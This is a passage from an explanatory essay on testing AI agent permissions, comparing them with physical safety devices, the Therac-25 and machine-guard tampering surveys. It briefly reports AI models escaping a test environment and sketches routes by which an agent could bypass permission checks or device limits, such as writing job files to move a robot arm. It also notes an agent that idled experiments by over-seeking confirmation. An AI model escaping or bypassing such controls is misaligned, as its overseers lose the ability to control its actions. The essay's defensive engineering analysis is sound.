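Unlike these methods, a live probe establishes which permissions are in force on a particular machine at a given time. It attempts a harmless action that the policy forbids and confirms that the action is refused. Engineers who maintain safety equipment run a similar check, called a proof test. A single attempt to reach the internet from the misconfigured test environment would have exposed the open connection that Anthropic and Irregular both thought was closed.

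If the shop uses its fictitious customer, a probe that wrongly succeeds costs nothing. Before the nightly agent starts, a script could run these steps with the same credential and network connection that the agent will use:

1. Refund $1 to the fictitious customer. The payment should succeed.
2. Request $501 on a fictitious order priced at $600. The payment service should refuse.
3. Try to cause the same $501 refund through the bulk-edit tool and the command line. Both should fail.
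4. Connect to an outside web address that the shop owns. The connection should fail.
5. Search the machine for any other credentials. There should be none.

The first step matters because an expired credential or a service outage would also cause refusals, and the probe would seem to pass. If the payment service requires approval above $200, it may also reject the $501 refund for lack of approval even though the ceiling is missing. The script should attach a valid approval so that only the ceiling can stop the refund. An ordinary script is better suited to this than the agent itself, because a well-behaved model might decline to attempt the forbidden refund, and the shop would learn nothing about the check.

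Having the launcher start the agent only after a successful probe largely answers the sceptic's objection, because the shop then tests each context when it occurs and needs no test for contexts that never occur. It would also catch settings nobody thought to list.

A probe covers only the routes that someone thought to try, so it would not have found the unknown software flaw through which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. Anthropic now recommends a broader search to its outside testers. Before an evaluation, the model under test should examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, stopping to report if it succeeds. Humans should supervise closely, and the model should have no internet access and ideally run inside a second sandbox. Anthropic suggests a lengthy search because testers may run an evaluation thousands of times. It also asks testers to confirm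 that each exercise has a solution, since agents often look for other ways forward when there isn't one.

Settings can also change after the probe has passed, so in a long run the shop can repeat the probe every hour. It should keep the script and its results where the agent can't edit them.

### When to check again

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Behavioural trials |
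| Tool added or altered | Search for new routes to each high-consequence action, and combination tests |
| Credential | The probe, and a review of everything the credential permits |
| Permission mode or harness version | Combination tests of the harness |
| Policy | The proof, before the new policy takes effect |
| New agent, or a new link between agents | The map of which agents can influence which |

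A new model doesn't affect a proof about the policy, because the model isn't part of the policy. But the new model may try routes that the old one never used, so the shop should search again for ways around the check. Some changes happen without the shop deciding on them, as when a tool's supplier adds a function in an update. The launcher can catch many of these by comparing the current versions and settings with the last set that passed and refusing to start the agent if they differ.

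The shop can use each method to cover what the others miss. It can prove that every policy stays below the ceiling, probe each configuration to confirm that the ceiling is enforced, and sample the agent's behaviour for mistakes that the ceiling allows. In the nightly job, 3,000 clean trials would bound wrong refunds at about three a night, and the ceiling would limit each to $500, so the expected loss would be at most about $1,500 a night. Without the ceiling, the trials would indicate how often the agent might go wrong but not how much money it could lose. The bound still depends on the trials resembling the real parcels, so the shop should draw the test cases from recent returns. It should also concentrate its trials on the contexts where it has the most to lose, such as the nightly job.

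## How software permissions differ from physical safety devices

The checks described so far, including the payment service's ceiling, are software, so a bad update or a changed setting can switch them off. Dangerous machines often have physical protection as well. Suppose the nightly agent has permission to start a press that flattens returned packaging in the shop's warehouse. The shop can restrict that permission to certain hours, and the press also has an interlock, a device that makes a dangerous action physically impossible until a safe condition holds.

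### How the devices work

The press's interlock is a switch on the guard door, wired into the circuit that powers the motor. When someone opens the door, the switch breaks the circuit and the press stops. The motor has no power until someone closes the door, so no command from the agent can restart the press before then.

A relief valve protects a tank or pipe from excess pressure. In the simplest type, a spring holds a disc over an opening. When the pressure pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and the fluid escapes. The valve needs no electricity or computer, and it opens whether the excess pressure comes from a faulty heater, a blocked outlet or a wrong command.

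An emergency stop works only if a person sees the danger and presses a button. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, written for a laboratory robot that moves sample plates, recommends one main button that stops the robot and every other device on the same safety circuit. Momentum may still carry the arm to the end of its travel. Operators may be unable to resume the interrupted work, so Agilent tells them not to use the button as a pause.

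Larger plants build electronic safety systems. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* describes these as having sensors that detect a dangerous condition, one or more computers that determine the response, and parts such as valves or brakes that carry it out. For example, a storage tank may have a control system that regulates filling and a separate safety system, with its own level sensor, computer and valve, that stops the tank from overflowing if the control system fails.

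### Failure on demand

A safety device can be broken for months without anyone noticing. If the switch on the press's door sticks in the closed position, the press runs normally, and the fault matters only when someone opens the door. Engineers find such faults with proof tests, for example by opening the door while the press is running empty. They rate the device by its probability of failure on demand, the average probability that it would fail to act when needed.

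Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive this probability from the rate of dangerous hidden failures, λ, and the time between tests, τ. Just after a successful test, the device works. After a time *t*, the probability that it has failed is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. Averaging over the interval between tests gives

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ*t* d*t* = λτ/2

Suppose the door switch averages one dangerous hidden failure a century, or 0.01 a year, and the shop tests it every year. Its probability of failure on demand is then 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, so it would fail about one time in 200 when someone needed it.

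The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems and sorts them into four safety integrity levels. These are the ranges for systems that are needed no more than about once a year:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
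| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The door switch's figure of 0.005 falls in level 2. If the shop tested the switch only every two years, the figure would double to 0.01, at the edge of level 1. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that someone repairs it promptly.

Devices that people need more often are rated differently, by dangerous failures per hour. This complicates rating the shop's refund ceiling in the same way. A "demand" on the ceiling is a refund request that it should block, and a well-behaved agent may make none for months, while one that misreads a form may make thousands in a night.

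The figure of 0.005 also covers only random hardware failures, such as wear. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Rausand's textbook, explains that IEC 61508 handles design errors, including software errors, through qualitative requirements. Suppliers must show how they designed, produced and tested the system, and higher safety integrity levels require more detail.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives an example with three pressure sensors, a computer and two shut-off valves. Its first calculation, which allows for faults that affect several parts at once, gives a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0013, corresponding to a risk reduction factor of 777. In the last calculation, the probability rises to 0.0034 and the factor drops to 295, mainly because this calculation assumes that the tests miss some failures. The valves account for most of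 the 0.0034, and the computer for less than a thousandth of it. The computer's share counts only hardware failures, so it is no evidence that the computer's program is correct.

### Independent layers

Plants usually have several layers of protection, such as a control system, an alarm that an operator answers, a relief valve and a fire wall. Rausand defines two layers as independent only if no common cause can disable both.

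The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the press had two door switches, either of which could stop it. If they failed independently, the probability that both had failed would average (λτ)²/3, or about 0.000033, which is 150 times better than one switch. In practice, some failures affect both, because the same dust gets into them or the same technician wires them wrongly. If a fraction β of failures is shared, the probability is approximately

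((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 10%, this comes to 0.00053. The second switch now makes the press only about nine times safer, and shared causes account for 95% of the remaining risk. A third identical switch would barely help. A switch of a different type, installed by someone else, would help more.

### Where a permission differs

| | Interlock on the press | Permission to start the press |
|---|---|---|
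| What it depends on | Whether the door is closed | Records, such as the agent's role, its credential and the time |
| How it fails | Parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure | The same fault recurs whenever the same conditions do |
| What it covers | One hazard, whatever its cause | Requests that pass through one enforcement point |
| What it takes to change it | A person at the machine | An edit from anywhere, possibly to many machines at once |
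| What a refusal does | Stops the press, which is usually safe | Leaves work undone, which may or may not be safe |

If a shop allows an AI agent to run a press only at night, when the warehouse should be empty, the permission depends on the clock. The press could then start while a cleaner was reaching into it, which a physical interlock would prevent. The shop could add a door sensor's reading to the permission check, but the check would then depend on the sensor, the network and the software that interprets the reading. Many of an agent's actions involve nothing physical to sense. For example, whether a customer deserves a refund depends on what happened and what the shop promised, so nobody can build an interlock for that decision.

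Software doesn't wear out, so a check that correctly refused a $501 refund yesterday will do so today unless someone has changed the program, its settings or the data it uses. But a refund check that lacks a rule fails on every request that needs the rule, whereas a door switch with a failure probability of 0.005 will probably work the next time someone opens the door. Duplicating the check doesn't help if the shop copies the same faulty rule into the harness and the payment service, because β is then 1 for that fault.

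A relief valve protects against one hazard, excess pressure, whatever the cause. A permission on an AI agent's refund tool controls only refunds made with that tool, so it misses refunds made by editing orders. A limit in the payment service works more like the valve because it covers both routes.

Someone has to go to the press to disable its door switch, but an administrator can disable a permission check from home, for every warehouse the company owns, in seconds and at no cost. After an incident, the company can just as easily tighten the permission everywhere at once.

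Cutting the power makes a press safe, but Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. An aircraft in flight is one example. Refusing an agent's tool call can likewise leave a system in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent runs a laboratory heater and its harness allows 100 commands an hour. If the 101st command would have turned the heater off, the refusal leaves it on. If an agent is replacing a master key and its approval expires when only half the servers have the new key, the servers may be unable to communicate. The operator has to determine in advance what state each refusal would leave the system in, and should let through the commands that return it to safety, even when the harness blocks others.

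### What Therac-25 shows

The best-known case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only eleven of the machines were in use. The overdoses caused deaths and serious injuries.

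The Therac-20, an earlier model, could work without its computer, which the makers had added for convenience. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to the software and dropped some of the hardware protection. It also reused software from the earlier machines. After the accidents, engineers found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had recognised them because the interlocks had prevented injuries.

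The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, but little evidence about the software alone. An agent's good record in the chat, where the harness holds large refunds, has the same limitation. Working protection can also conceal faults, so when the payment service refuses a refund, the shop should find out why the agent requested it instead of just counting the refusal as a success.

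AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but the faults had been there from the start. The analysis still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. That is a million times lower than where the strictest range in IEC 61508 begins, and the standard doesn't try to express this kind of risk as a single number.

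After the second overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that the machine was safer. In November 1985, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed. In March 1986, a hospital in Tyler, Texas, reported an overdose, and AECL replied that one was impossible. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, it overdosed another patient. AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors in the 1987 recall.

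The Therac-25 overdoses are strong evidence for keeping an independent safety layer, but they don't show that hardware is always the better choice. Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. One person had written the software over several years with little documentation, and parts of the program could interfere with each other through shared memory. Better engineering might have prevented the overdoses without hardware interlocks.

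Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions that nobody planned for, rather than from coding errors like the Therac-25's. The shop's missing $200 rule is an omission of this kind. A second layer catches it only if its designers thought of the case. In *The Therac-25*, a look back thirty years later, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that companies still use.

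### Physical devices are bypassed too

Workers also defeat physical devices. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed 940 people, mostly inspectors and workplace safety specialists, about German metalworking companies. Respondents estimated that just under 37% of the protective devices on machines were defeated, permanently or for particular tasks. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third. The study relied on estimates because inspecting some 133,000 companies was impractical.

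The researchers also examined 202 cases in which inspectors had found a defeated device or employees had pointed one out. In 58% of them, the machine dated from 1995 or later, so the problem wasn't limited to old equipment. Respondents to an open question about why people defeat guards most often mentioned time, with about 43% of answers concerning faster work, time pressure or higher output.

A newer survey found a somewhat lower share. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, published in February 2024 by DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10%. The lower share doesn't establish that tampering has declined, because the newer survey counted machines instead of devices, covered more industries and relied on people who chose to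 respond. However, a majority of respondents thought tampering had become less common over the previous ten years.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware of the tampering. The tasks they named most often were finding and fixing faults (63%), setting up the machine (52%) and repairs (51%). KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) explains that many machines have no safe way to do such work, and DGUV notes that some maintenance is impossible without bypassing the device. In the newer survey, 45% said that people often or always defeat movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less.

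Software users turn off approval prompts for similar reasons. The remedy used for machines, a safe mode for unusual work, should therefore work for agents too. If staff sometimes need the agent to correct a batch of wrong refunds, the shop can create a separate role for that task, with a named supervisor and its own limit. Otherwise someone will eventually give the agent an administrator's credential to get the job done.

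Even so, tampering with a machine is easier to see. An inspector can spot a taped-down switch, but a changed setting leaves a trace only if the software keeps a log. Apfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their 202 cases may overrepresent visible tampering compared with software changes.

A European standard requires that an interlock not be easy to defeat by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, a coin or a tool needed for the machine's normal use. The same test is useful for an AI agent's permission check. The agent's readily available objects are its command line, the files it can edit and any credentials on its machine. If the agent could remove the check using only those, the check fails the test.

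Physical safety also depends increasingly on programmable equipment. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to compromise the programmable safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

### Limits held elsewhere

Some protections combine features of a device and a permission. Suppose the shop's bank lets it cap the refund account's total daily payouts. The cap is software, but it resembles a relief valve in that it covers every payment from the account, whichever tool, agent or stolen key caused it. It is also largely independent of the shop, so a bug in the payment service or a live key on a test machine wouldn't change it.

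If the nightly refunds normally total about $180,000, a $200,000 cap would limit the loss even if the shop's own controls failed completely. The cap wouldn't stop the agent from paying the wrong customers within that total, and it might block legitimate refunds on a busy night. The cap is also no longer independent of the shop's controls if the agent's machine stores the login that can change it.

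A write-once backup reduces the harm instead of preventing the action. Data written to it can't be changed or deleted until a set date. If PocketOS had made such a backup every night, it would have lost at most a day of bookings in the deletion, instead of three months' worth. A tape on a shelf is closer to a physical device, because no remote command can erase it. An online service enforces the same rule in software, and its protection depends on whether an administrator can shorten the retention period. Neither helps if the agent publishes the records, because a backup can't make leaked data secret again.

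A hardware key is a small device that stores a cryptographic key and, in many versions, signs a request only after someone touches it. A remote agent can't produce this physical touch, so the touch shows that a person was present, though not that the person understood the request. An employee who touches the key dozens of times a day can develop the same approval fatigue as one who clicks a button. A key that stays plugged in and signs without a touch is much like a credential stored on the machine.

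### The Model Hardware Standard

An agent's permissions can affect physical safety when it operates equipment. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments, robot arms and other machines. Its central part is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. The agent uses simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature.

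The driver also includes facts that an agent couldn't learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write these facts as tags in ordinary language or give them to an agent that interviews them. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on an arm's speed and angles as an example.

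This arrangement attaches the limits to the device, so every agent that uses the driver gets the same limits, whatever its role. That brings operators closer to a context-invariant check, but the limits still depend on what people say about the device. If a user enters the wrong maximum speed, every agent gets the wrong limit, just as a wrong "test" label makes every check that uses it unreliable. If an agent wrote the tags after an interview, someone else should compare the reference file with the manufacturer's manual.

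Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the driver or the device refuses a command that exceeds a limit, but it seems to be the driver. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis on an IT company's blog, describes the driver as enforcing the limits, although the specification was not public when noze checked on August 29. One instrument in Carnegie Mellon University's trial had an on-screen interface but no programming interface, so the software around it presumably had to enforce any limit typed into a tag. A device may have its own protection, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit in a robot's controller, but the standard doesn't add these to devices that lack them.

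The Carnegie Mellon trial provides the only published test of the limits. The researchers connected a robot arm, a machine that dispenses liquids, a plate reader and several cameras, which ran on three computers. They then induced six faults:

- a missing sample plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that the software couldn't reach
- an active emergency stop

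According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. These checks are more like interlocks than ordinary permissions are, because they depend on the state of the equipment and not on who sent the command. With the disconnected camera and the unreachable device, the system also lacked information, so refusing to move was the safe response.

Six faults are a small sample, as noze points out. If they were a random selection, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39%. Showing a rate below 0.01, which level 2 requires, would take about 300 different faults with no failures. Repeating the same six wouldn't count, since software tends to give the same answer each time. All six were equipment faults present before it started. The trial's reported results include no cases of an agent requesting a speed above its limit, a fault during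 a movement or two faults at once.

An agent might also get around a limit in a driver. At Carnegie Mellon, for example, a scheduling program reads job files from a folder and sends commands to the robot arm. An agent with command-line access and permission to write to that folder might be able to move the arm without using the driver. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to restrict access to the folder or put the limit in the arm's own controller.

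Other trials show that limits on individual commands can't catch every problem. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude was tuning how fast a machine should dispense liquids when bubbles caused an error. It kept retrying in the same well with different settings, which made more bubbles, until researchers explained the physical cause. Each command could have been within the machine's limits. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, Claude often waited for a person to confirm actions it considered even slightly risky, which left some experiments idle all night. The team preferred this to an agent that was too bold, which is reasonable for a laser that can safely sit idle.

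QuEra also had the agent write a script that then ran without it. In a test with induced disturbances, the script restored the laser's frequency in 695 of 700 attempts. Such a script is easier to verify than an agent, because testers can run the same program hundreds of times before anyone relies on it. The limits still have to apply to the script, which may act much faster than a person could intervene.

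Noze argues that protection has to be in the driver, because isolating the software can't undo a collision, and that human checkpoints should supplement it. Noze is right about isolation, but a driver is also software, and the Therac-25 is a warning against making software the last barrier between a machine and a person. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions based on AI from January 20, 2027.

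### What software can borrow

Software layers can be made independent, but only if they don't share the same weaknesses. The shop's harness and payment service could have different administrators, and someone other than the harness's author could write the payment service's limit from the company's refund policy. The payment service should also take the order's price from its own records, so that a wrong price in the harness doesn't cause both checks to fail. If one administrator's login can change both limits, anyone who steals that password can remove both, however different the code is.

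Refusal by default also applies to software permissions, except for commands that make a system safer. In the warehouse, the agent's permission to start the press should lapse if the door sensor stops reporting, but its permission to stop the press should never lapse.

Switches need regular testing because they wear out. Permissions need it too, because people change settings without realising what they have disabled. The formula can give a rough idea of how often to test. Suppose staff accidentally disable the refund ceiling twice a year, which is an invented figure because nobody has measured how often this happens. If the shop tests the ceiling once a week, it will be missing about 2 × (1/52) / 2, or 1.9%, of the time. With a daily test, it will be missing about 0.3% of the time. These low averages are less reassuring than they would be for a switch, because an agent could send thousands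 of refunds while the ceiling was missing.

A test must also cover every way the protection can fail. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a hypothetical valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and is fully tested only when the plant shuts down every four years. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which catches faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, reduces this to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 0.014, because the remaining faults stay hidden until the next shutdown. Similarly, the shop gains little by probing the refund tool every hour if it never probes the bulk-edit tool.

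HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons tests miss faults, and some of those reasons also apply to agents. Engineers can't test certain parts without destroying them, and can't test others while the plant is running. Similarly, a shop can't safely test a ban on an agent deleting customer records by having it try to delete real ones, so the shop has to use a decoy record and confirm that the same rule protects the real records.

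A permission can't acquire a safety integrity level just because it has refused every request so far. Past refusals don't give a failure rate for untried requests, and the standard's route for software relies on examining how it was built. A permission also can't make an action physically impossible, because anyone who can change the software, credential or record it depends on can change the outcome.

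Where an agent's action could injure someone, the permission should supplement a physical safety device, never replace it. If the shop lets the agent start the press, the door switch should stay wired directly into the motor's power supply, with no connection the agent could use to override it. Most of the agent's other work has no such switch. For refunds, the nearest substitute is a limit that another organisation controls, such as the bank's daily cap.
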